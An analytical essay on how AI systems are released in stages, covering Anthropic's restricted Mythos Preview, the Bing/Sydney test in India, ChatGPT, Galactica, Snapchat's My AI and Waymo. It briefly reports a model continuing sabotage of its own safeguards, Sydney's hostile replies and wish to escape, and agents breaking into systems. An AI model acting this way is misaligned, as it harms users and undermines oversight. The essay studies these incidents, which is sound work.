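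The model could also write working attacks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

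Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have similar models and that some might release them without adequate protection, so it wanted defenders to repair important software first. It also said it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous output. According to the system card, Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction.

The announcement named 12 launch partners: Anthropic itself and 11 outside organisations. These were the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Their terms restricted them to cybersecurity work.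 Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, examine finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the devices on their networks, and stage attacks on their own systems. It asked them to share what they learned where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $125 per million output tokens.

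On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which were mostly missing from the original group. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so it was under pressure to widen access before defenders lost their head start.

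### What the partners found, and how much they fixed

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a new version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

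Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and gave more detail about these scans. Far fewer flaws were repaired than found.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
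| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some flaws were reported without an outside check because the maintainers asked for that, so the last two rows aren't simply a subset of those above. Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Most open-source maintainers had far less staff than Cloudflare or Mozilla, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

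A head start protects people only if defenders fix flaws, not just find them, before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. It also pointed out that the software industry's usual 90-day period for repairs had not yet passed.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier found it "fishy" that so few flaws had been patched and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project, when Anthropic was reporting 421 fixes. One list in the ledger contained 70 flaws with standard public identifiers, and the main list contained 82. Neither these nor the entries under a second numbering system added up to 421.

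Developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing a notice, which explains some of that gap but not why two lists from the same company disagree. VulnCheck suspects careless use of AI in compiling the ledger, but still considers tools like Claude very valuable for finding flaws. Mozilla's fixes are better evidence than Anthropic's totals because other people can inspect the product that contains them.

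### Two leaks from restricted releases

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers whose applications it approved. The Verge reported that someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan about a week later. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were already sharing them directly with one another. Programmers soon had the smallest version running on laptops.

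Access to Mythos Preview leaked even sooner. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through an outside supplier's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, and an employee of a contractor appears to have helped. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the supplier or affected its own core systems.

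| | LLaMA (2023) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders got | The model's files | The ability to send requests |
| What the developer could stop | Downloads from websites that cooperated | All further use, once it found the route |
| What the developer could see | Almost nothing | Requests passing through its service |
| What outsiders kept | A complete model that they could alter | Answers they had already saved |

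Anthropic was in a much better position than Meta, although its model was far more dangerous. But it could not shut out the intruders until it knew about them, and they had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg's report appeared. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they still had access then and had not used the model for cyberattacks, though only their own restraint seems to have prevented this.

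David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A calculation supports this. If 50 organisations each give the model to 100 employees, and each employee has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that none of the 5,000 does so is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but this is a guess.

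Adding 150 organisations makes another leak more likely, so it was sensible to add security requirements for new members. For its later Mythos models, Anthropic also keeps usage records for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some customers are exempt. These records would help the company trace an intruder. A developer that shares a model with hundreds of organisations should expect some unauthorised use and plan how to detect it.

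### Who gets chosen, and who hears about it

A developer that picks its own testers may pick friendly ones, and testers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic published two unfavorable findings from outside tests of Mythos Preview, which is somewhat reassuring. Andon Labs found that early versions acted more aggressively than previous Claude models when told to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting. In other outside tests, which began with a conversation in which the model had apparently already sabotaged its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

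Anthropic still decided how to present outside groups' findings. One day after publishing the system card, it corrected its account of findings by another group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. Readers can compare a company's account with the testers' own only if testers are free to publish separately. After the July incidents, Anthropic began talks with the evaluation organisation METR about a review with access to all the transcripts, which would rely less on the company's selection of them.

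Confidentiality is easier to defend for some findings than others. Delaying publication of an unpatched flaw in a banking system protects the public, because criminals could use it. That argument doesn't apply when a tester finds that the model deceives its users or ignores instructions. A contract could require testers to keep security flaws confidential but let them publish findings about the model's own behaviour. Anthropic reported no serious alignment incidents in a small trial with outside partners before launch, but a trial with a few organisations doing specialised work gives little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

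The audience was also mostly large firms. Of the 11 outside launch partners, only the Linux Foundation was not a big company. Anthropic replies that these companies' software runs on billions of devices, so one repair at Microsoft or Apple protects people who have never heard of the project. This is a strong reason to start with them, and the June expansion partly addressed the complaint by adding suppliers to hospitals and utilities.

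The division of money is harder to defend. Anthropic offered credits, mainly for finding flaws, worth up to 25 times what it donated to the open-source groups that would have to cope with the resulting reports. This ratio slightly overstates the imbalance, because a dollar of credit presumably costs Anthropic less than a dollar. But by May the bottleneck was fixing flaws, and volunteers were doing much of that work.

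### Telling a safety restriction from a commercial one

Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Schneier called Project Glasswing a "fantastic PR move". Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement, but thought the caution was justified this time. All three could be right, since a restriction can both protect the public and advertise the product.

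Motives are hard to observe, so it is more useful to ask whether a restriction works the way a safety measure should. For a start, the developer should be able to name a danger that others can check. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi contrasts the vague worries about GPT-2 in 2019 with the specific danger in 2026 that anyone with a credit card could get attacks on nearly all software. Willison looked up the OpenBSD flaw and confirmed that the fix was to 27-year-old code, which showed that the flaw was real but not that only Mythos Preview could have found it.

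Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding it did little to stop attackers, who could have used a rival model. Anthropic's comparisons with its own earlier models don't address his claim. The UK AI Security Institute provides better evidence. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. These tests measured more than the ability to find flaws, but the result suggests that the model did offer attackers something new.

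A safety restriction should also depend on conditions that the developer can eventually meet. Anthropic said in April that it would offer models of this class more widely once it had adequate safeguards. By November, it was selling Claude Fable 5.2, which has such safeguards, to the public and restricting Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer, to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that both use the same underlying model, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why the public gets the model but not the dangerous functions.

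Limited computing capacity may partly explain why Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small audience in April, since fewer users need less computing. Mythos Preview cost about three times as much to use as Mythos 5.2 does now, which would be consistent with a model that was expensive to run. Anthropic also noted in a risk report that it was using Mythos Preview heavily for its own work. None of this shows that capacity drove the decision, but a company short of computing capacity would have had a reason besides safety to limit access.

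OpenAI's later conduct weakens Altman's criticism. In September it released GPT-6 Astra to the public but at first limited the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, so it evidently also thought that some hacking abilities should go to selected users first. Altman could still object to how Anthropic publicised its decision.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to classify. On 28 October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, when only selected users could try it. A top ranking for a model most people can't use is good publicity, whatever the reason for the restriction. The restriction alone is equally consistent with a safety trial, a product preview or a shortage of computing capacity. To present it as a safety measure, Google would need to explain what danger it was guarding against, why the people it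 chose were suitable, and what result would lead it to give everyone else access.

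## Launching in one region first

A regional launch gives access to people the developer has not vetted, but excludes most of the world. How much this improves safety depends on whether any harm stays within the region.

### What a border separates

Language is the most obvious difference between regions. A developer that opens a chatbot only in Britain will get few requests in Hindi, so it can put off testing in Hindi. Culture affects which answers people find offensive, as Microsoft discovered with Xiaoice in China. Laws also differ, and they can limit where a trial can run. Utah's acne pilot covers only Utah because the state can relax only its own rules.

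The developer's ability to respond also varies by place. A company needs people who can read complaints in the local language, understand why an answer caused offence, and reach an engineer who can act. Many companies have almost no one who can do this outside their home country.

Limiting an online service to one region restricts who can use it, but not where its outputs can spread. Suppose Larch is open only in Canada, and a user there gets it to write a convincing false story about an election in Kenya. The user can post the story online, where Kenyan voters can read it without having access to Larch.

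The limit therefore protects users much better than it protects everyone else. If Larch gives bad medical advice, releasing it to a tenth as many people means about a tenth as many patients get it. But one person in the region may be enough to spread a fake video or a jailbreak.

### The warning from India

Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot in a few countries before its wider launch, and users there reported the fault that later embarrassed the company. Warren reports in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* that a bot code-named Sydney had been answering some Bing users since late 2020. Microsoft says the tests started in India. Users in India and China spotted the bot in the first half of 2021, with a notice describing it as experimental.

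Those early versions ran on older models. Warren's sources say Sydney had far less personality until late 2022, after OpenAI shared a much stronger model with Microsoft that summer. Two years of mostly uneventful testing were therefore weak evidence of how the later version would behave.

On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), when Gupta threatened to report the bot, it replied that nobody would listen or care and called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled ones that many other people got three months later.

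According to Semafor, another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered on the forum didn't understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without anyone complaining. He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

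Engineers had read the reports of the Windows update deleting files and misjudged them. In this case, it seems nobody who could have judged the complaint ever saw it, because Microsoft had put the test in a different place from the people who understood it. One employee who knew about the test and read the forum each morning could have passed the complaint on 11 weeks before the launch.

### A million testers in 169 countries

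Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Warren's sources say that the company brought the announcement forward from later that month to counter Google's chatbot, Bard. The preview had a waiting list but hardly any regional limit. Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023) reports that the company admitted more than a million people in 169 countries within two weeks.

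The trouble came mostly in long conversations. In one, Bing told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, says that chats of 15 or more questions could make the bot repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company hadn't intended. It suggests this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes matched the user's tone. Two years later, Grok's instructions led it to imitate users on X in a similar way.

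The same post reports that 71% of users gave Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, and says most readers won't run into the problem. Both statements may well have been true, but as with ChatGPT's flattery, a system could get good ratings on average and still have a serious fault.

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each chat to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the earlier conversation, which kept confusion or hostility from building up. The company said that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. But if each of the preview's million testers had held one chat, that 1% would have been 10,000 chats.

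The limit was a simple fix that took effect at once, and Microsoft didn't need to fully understand the fault to apply it. But it also cut off harmless long chats, and people who liked them objected. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns, and by 1 June it had reached 30 per chat and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

Microsoft presented the episode as a reason to test in public. The company wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long chats, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that these things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be right about a lab, but members of the public in India had already discovered hostile replies in ordinary use. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*,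 OpenAI had also warned Microsoft that its early model could give inaccurate or bizarre responses.

The wider preview brought in people who set out to provoke the bot and talked to it for two hours, and it produced enough bad examples to reveal a pattern. A handful of forum posts might not have shown that conversation length mattered, but they should have been enough to make Microsoft investigate.

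### The safety review that the test bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. According to Microsoft, the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and later used them to review GPT-4.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India without the board's approval. He had heard this from others. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

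Microsoft has since abandoned part of that denial. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, summarising a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, says the company confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The investigation also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, and that Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it only informally, after a board meeting. Windows Central describes a separate Wall Street Journal report that the joint safety board had not properly approved the test.

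According to Madhyamam, Microsoft confirmed which model it used but not whether it skipped the review. The evidence that it skipped the review comes from former insiders and reporters, but several accounts agree, and the company's first denial relied on a claim about the model that turned out to be false.

A company can easily treat a small foreign trial as part of development and save its formal review for the launch at home. But the trial in India had already released the model to members of the public there. A review meant to precede a model's first release should happen before any member of the public uses it, in any country.

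### BlenderBot 3, Bard and Sora

Three other companies started close to home, and none of them kept the output there.

| System | First audience | What the limit prevented | What spread anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Adults in the United States | Most direct use of the public demo abroad | Its worst remarks, and smaller versions of the model |
| Google's Bard, February to May 2023 | Trusted testers, then a waiting list in the United States and Britain | Mass use in languages and countries Google hadn't prepared for | A factual error in Google's own advertisement |
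| OpenAI's Sora app, autumn 2025 | Invited iPhone users in the United States and Canada | Most direct use elsewhere | The videos |

Within days of its launch, BlenderBot 3 had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and false claims about the 2020 American election. It had also criticised Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and news outlets in countries without access quoted the criticism. Meta kept the demo running and said that users had flagged nearly 300 of 260,000 messages (0.11%) as inappropriate. Most of the damage was to Meta's reputation, and restricting the demo to the United States did not limit that damage. Meta had also published the weights of smaller versions of the model, so researchers anywhere could run those without visiting the American site.

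Google made its first public mistake with Bard in February 2023, before the public could use the system. It published an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Restricting who can use a system doesn't prevent this kind of mistake if the developer publishes the system's answers without checking them.

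When Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023, it capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. Bing's trouble with long chats had been in the news for weeks. Google hasn't said whether it was copying Microsoft's cap on Bing chats, but a company that launches second can learn from the first company's users as well as its own.

Sora was the hardest test of a regional limit because the app was designed for making videos to share. OpenAI launched it on 30 September 2025, and people downloaded it more than a million times in under five days, although they needed an invitation. Users made videos of famous characters and dead celebrities, then posted them on other networks. Within weeks, Japan's government had asked OpenAI not to infringe the copyright of anime and manga, though Japan wasn't one of the launch countries. OpenAI also stopped users from depicting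 Martin Luther King Jr. after his family's estate objected.

Sora's invitation requirement and regional limits slowed how quickly the number of people making videos grew, which gave OpenAI some time to change its rules on characters and real people. But they gave almost no protection to the people shown in the videos, who might live anywhere. The safeguards that helped those people were restrictions on what Sora would make, such as requiring a living person's consent before users could put that person in a video.

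### When the law keeps a product out

Developers often leave a country out of an AI product's launch because they haven't met the local legal requirements, or don't want to, rather than because they think the product is unsafe. In May 2023 Google opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories but left out the European Union. In June the Irish data protection regulator said that Google hadn't yet given it the information it needed. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after telling users more about how it handled their data and giving them more control over it.

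Google evidently didn't think Bard was too dangerous for the public, because it was offering it almost everywhere else. The delay was still relevant to safety, since the regulator was protecting people's personal data and Google changed the product in response. But the delay isn't evidence about whether Bard's answers were accurate or harmful, because the regulator hadn't been assessing that.

One way to tell whether a developer delayed a regional launch for legal or safety reasons is to look at what ended the delay. The obstacle was legal if the developer launched the unchanged model after filing documents, but the developer was judging safety if it waited for a test result, such as an acceptable error rate in the local language. A company may blame a law it dislikes for a delay with other causes, so its explanation deserves some suspicion unless the regulator confirms it.

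### How Waymo moves from city to city

Limiting a launch to one region works much better for driverless taxis, because a car in Phoenix can't endanger people in Boston. Alphabet's Waymo also opens its service to one audience after another within each city.

Waymo began its San Francisco service in August 2021 by carrying selected members of the public with a trained specialist behind the wheel. In March 2022 it removed the specialist, but only for rides by its own employees. It got permission to carry the public without a driver that November, and to charge for such rides in August 2023. It opened the service to everyone in June 2024. Removing the human driver was the riskiest step, and Waymo's employees took that risk before public passengers did, but pedestrians and cyclists had no such protection and were never asked for consent.

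California requires companies to get separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and carrying passengers. Texas for years required nothing comparable, so Waymo largely decided for itself what evidence it needed there. Waymo says its system undergoes a safety review in addition to its analysis of crash records.

Waymo's safety data covers 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. EVwire reports Waymo's published comparison with human drivers over that distance. Dividing each difference in crashes by its percentage gives the approximate number of crashes that percentage is based on.

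| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected from human drivers | Involving Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 94% | 45 | About 48 | About 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | About 373 | About 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | About 862 | About 155 |

The 94% figure is based on only about three crashes. With so few, the long-run average for the same distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would make the reduction about 82%, still a very large improvement. The comparison can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 90 million miles, so 220 million miles is too short to measure a change in that rate.

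A fair comparison also has to match driving conditions. Waymo (2023) lists road type, traffic, pedestrian density, weather and hours of operation among the factors to account for. A car that avoids snow and motorways will have a different record from the average American car even if it drives no better.

The Verge reports other doubts from critics, along with Waymo's replies. One is that some of the cars have nobody inside to hurt, but this can't explain most of the difference. Even if Waymo's cars drove empty for half their miles and nobody was hurt during those miles, injury crashes would fall by half, not by 82%. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that Waymo has driven a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. With the newer mileage, the fraction is about 0.007%. But the reliability of the comparison depends on how many crashes there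 were to count, not on Waymo's share of all American driving, just as a good opinion poll needs only a few thousand voters.

Outside researchers at IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, have also checked the record. Their study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, counted 64 crashes that met its own definition of serious enough to report to the police. That was one every 780,000 miles, over about 50 million driverless miles.

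This evidence comes mostly from cities where Waymo already operates. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) notes that the June analysis covered five areas and included Atlanta for the first time, about a year after the public service there began. Waymo couldn't have waited for a comparable record before opening in Atlanta. The figures above imply that human drivers would have one serious-injury crash per 4.6 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles in a new city without such a crash to show that it does better than human drivers there. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week would take more than two and a half years to cover that distance.

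Less serious crashes happen more often. Human drivers would have about four injury crashes per million miles, so roughly 770,000 miles without one would be enough, and the same fleet would drive that far in about eight weeks. Developers can therefore learn in the first months in a city whether something is badly wrong, but they need other cities, simulations and driving with a specialist on board to be confident about the worst crashes.

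Limiting Waymo's cars to certain cities confines each crash to one place, but a software fault can put people at risk in every city at once because the cars run much the same software everywhere. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars in Atlanta and Austin illegally passed stopped school buses. Sharing software also lets Waymo fix all its cars after it finds a problem in one city.

### Whose country becomes the test site

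The objection to test markets is that companies may choose places where they face few consequences for mistakes. People in a smaller or poorer country may have weaker regulators, fewer journalists whose work the company reads, and less chance of winning compensation. Customers elsewhere then benefit from fixes to the faults these people find. In October 2017 Facebook tried moving news publishers' posts out of the main feed in six countries, including Sri Lanka, Bolivia and Serbia. Local journalists lost readers and protested that their democracies weren't a laboratory. Facebook ended the test the following March.

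Companies can reply that somebody has to go first, and that leaving a place out of testing doesn't make it safe. Trials in California would never have revealed Larch's dangerous advice in Yoruba. If companies kept AI trials out of poorer countries, people there would get systems tuned to other people's languages, roads and laws, and would discover the faults after everyone else had stopped looking. In its discussion of Bing, The Decoder argues more broadly that large models can help society only if developers build them together with society.

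That reply justifies testing in India to find out how a chatbot works for Indians, but not because bad publicity would be less likely to reach Seattle. The World Medical Association's rules for research on people make a similar distinction: a study of a vulnerable group should respond to that group's own needs, and the group should stand to benefit from the results. The Bing test did badly by that standard. According to the New Yorker, users didn't know they were trying GPT-4. Those who complained got no useful answer, and Microsoft launched with the fault still there. Semafor adds that the company didn't at first disclose that it had tested the bot in India.

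India has about 180 million monthly ChatGPT users, according to Madhyamam, which makes it too large a market for companies to ignore. That gives Indian users some influence, but people in Laos or Malawi have less. A developer that wants to test in such a place should tell people what it is testing, employ someone there who can stop the test, and fix the problems people report before using the results to launch elsewhere. It should also be willing to run the same kind of trial at home. Waymo's record is easier to defend partly because it tested early in San Francisco, near its headquarters, where its engineers walk the streets and the local press reports on stalled cars.

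## Opening to everyone at once

A company that doesn't want to choose which country gets a new system first can release it to everyone on the same day. OpenAI defends early release as iterative deployment, which means putting each system into real use, studying what goes wrong, and using the lessons to make the next one safer. Unlike in a staged release, each step can be a new model that goes straight to everyone.

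### The argument and its four premises

The argument for early public release needs four things to be true.

1. Laboratory tests miss real uses. OpenAI wrote in July 2026: "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."
2. Early harms are small and reversible. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that releasing weaker versions first would leave fewer situations in which it had only one chance to get things right.
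3. Lessons from one system apply to stronger ones. In OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, the company wrote that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.
4. Society adapts better to gradual change. In the same post, OpenAI called it "an advantage for safety" that models had been growing more useful steadily. In August 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcaster that "society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

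If all four are true, holding models back is dangerous. The developer would learn little from each model it held back, and the public would eventually meet a much stronger system without any experience of weaker ones. This reasoning supports OpenAI's claim that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

The company describes this as a change of mind. It once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all mental work, to arrive as a sudden leap, and says it first held back GPT-2 for this reason. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and disputes that history. He says that publishing the model in steps was already iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reports his larger complaint, that the new post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a serious problem if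 real use is also the main way to find out what is dangerous, because developers would then get the evidence needed to stop a release only after it had happened.

OpenAI's post did say that the company might restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release tools that the model had developed instead of the model itself. It was doing the first of these by April 2026, when Mother Jones (2026) reported that its next model was going only to selected companies. In July OpenAI used "iterative deployment" to describe a small internal trial, so the term no longer implies a public launch.

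Altman still defends broad access. In October he said the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He counted hacks and scams among these, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. Revell presents this as a reply to Anthropic's call for slower development (2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). Stanciuc notes that Altman had backed that call three weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible, since a company can develop stronger models more slowly and still offer its existing ones to everyone.

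Altman's latest statement came on 18 November 2026 at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, where he described the incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into companies and government systems as learning experiences. According to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the event, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he defended iterative deployment on the grounds that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, also quotes him as saying that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted". His position now seems to be that public release is right for models that can cause ordinary harms and wrong for those that could cause catastrophic ones. That is easier to defend than his 2025 position, but it requires OpenAI to know which kind of model it has before the public tries it.

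### What ChatGPT's makers expected

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, free and without a waiting list. Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* reports that staff saw it as a "research preview" of two-year-old technology and wanted public feedback to help fix its flaws. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, published three years after the launch, reports that some employees feared the company was rushing out an unfinished product, and that Altman hoped to beat a competitor to market.

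Willison (2023) quotes a press account of a betting pool among OpenAI staff on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise ChatGPT had launched.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its announcement warned that the system sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, which became its best-known fault. After the launch, OpenAI learned where those answers would end up. Within a week, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT because people were posting wrong ones faster than volunteers could check them. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 over worries about cheating, then reversed the ban in May. In June, a federal judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing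 that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented.

Any competent tester could have got ChatGPT to invent court cases. It would have been much harder to predict that a lawyer with 30 years' experience would ask ChatGPT whether the cases were real and believe the answer. The incident is therefore good evidence that laboratory tests miss real uses, but weaker evidence that they miss faults in the model.

A large closed beta might have revealed the case of the lawyer, and would almost certainly have revealed students using ChatGPT for essays. It could not have shown what happened to Stack Overflow, where each wrong answer was a minor nuisance but thousands arriving at once caused trouble. Effects that appear only with many users are the best reason for a public launch, but also a reason to worry about one, because the people who have to deal with them may not be the developer's customers.

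Some faults were quicker to fix than others. OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in the first few months and trained it to resist jailbreaks users were sharing. In April 2023, after Italy's data protection authority had blocked the service, the company let users keep their conversations out of its training data and added an age check for Italians. To help teachers, it had released a detector in January 2023, but the tool recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it in July. Later models still invented facts, a fault that comes from how language models work and that user reports can't easily fix.

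### Why Galactica lasted three days

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a model with much the same fault. Galactica was trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works, and Meta said it could summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Users soon got it to write about the history of bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried it on subjects he knew and found that it was wrong or biased every time but sounded authoritative. Meta took the demo down on 17 November.

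The obvious explanation is that Meta promised more. An invented reference defeats the purpose of a scientific assistant, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for a birthday poem wants it to invent things. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human feedback to decline many harmful requests. Galactica relied more on a crude filter, which blocked some searches about racism and AIDS but not the one about crushed glass. Warnings don't explain the difference, because Meta's website also warned that the model could make things up.

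Galactica and ChatGPT also had different first users. Scientists tested Galactica on their own fields, where they could quickly spot false claims, while most people who tried ChatGPT asked about things they couldn't check or didn't need to. If the purpose of opening a system early is to find its faults, Galactica had the better audience, and Meta closed the demo partly because those users were so good at finding them.

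Meta may also have had less patience for bad publicity, because it had been through a similar embarrassment with BlenderBot 3 that August and had a much larger business to protect than OpenAI. This is a guess, but it fits the fact that neither company's decision matched the amount of harm. Meta took down Galactica's demo, though it probably misled very few people, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT online even though the chatbot's fabrications reached a court.

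Researchers could still download Galactica's weights after Meta closed the public demo, but Meta could no longer learn from the public's use of it. Iterative deployment relies on developers responding to evidence of harm, but the first few days after a launch mostly produce evidence of how people feel about the product.

### Teenagers on Snapchat

The claim that early harms are small also assumes that users can tell when they are being harmed and complain about it. Snap's release of a chatbot to teenagers on its messaging app, Snapchat, tested this assumption. The chatbot, My AI, was built on OpenAI's technology. Snap gave it to paying subscribers in February 2023 and opened it in April to all users, who could be as young as 13. My AI appeared at the top of every user's chat list, and at first only paying subscribers could remove it.

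Snap had already been warned in March, while only subscribers had access, when the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that My AI had told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol and cannabis at a party. When another tester posed as a 13-year-old planning a trip with a 31-year-old man, the bot failed to recognise the danger. An actual 13-year-old might have liked such an answer, as many people liked GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, and wouldn't have reported it.

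Snap replied in early April that only 0.01% of My AI's responses broke its rules, and that it would start taking users' ages into account. By June, it reported that people had sent the bot more than 10 billion messages. If each got a response, that rate would mean a million responses that broke the rules. The true figure could be higher, because a reviewer or filter checking for forbidden content can miss an answer that is harmless to an adult but dangerous to a child.

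In October 2023 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over its chatbot, My AI. The regulator had provisionally found that Snap did not adequately assess the privacy risks to users, particularly those aged 13 to 17, before launching the bot. If the regulator had confirmed the finding, Snap might have had to stop offering My AI in Britain until it had done a proper assessment. Snap carried out a fuller one, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case without a penalty, satisfied that the company now complied with the law.

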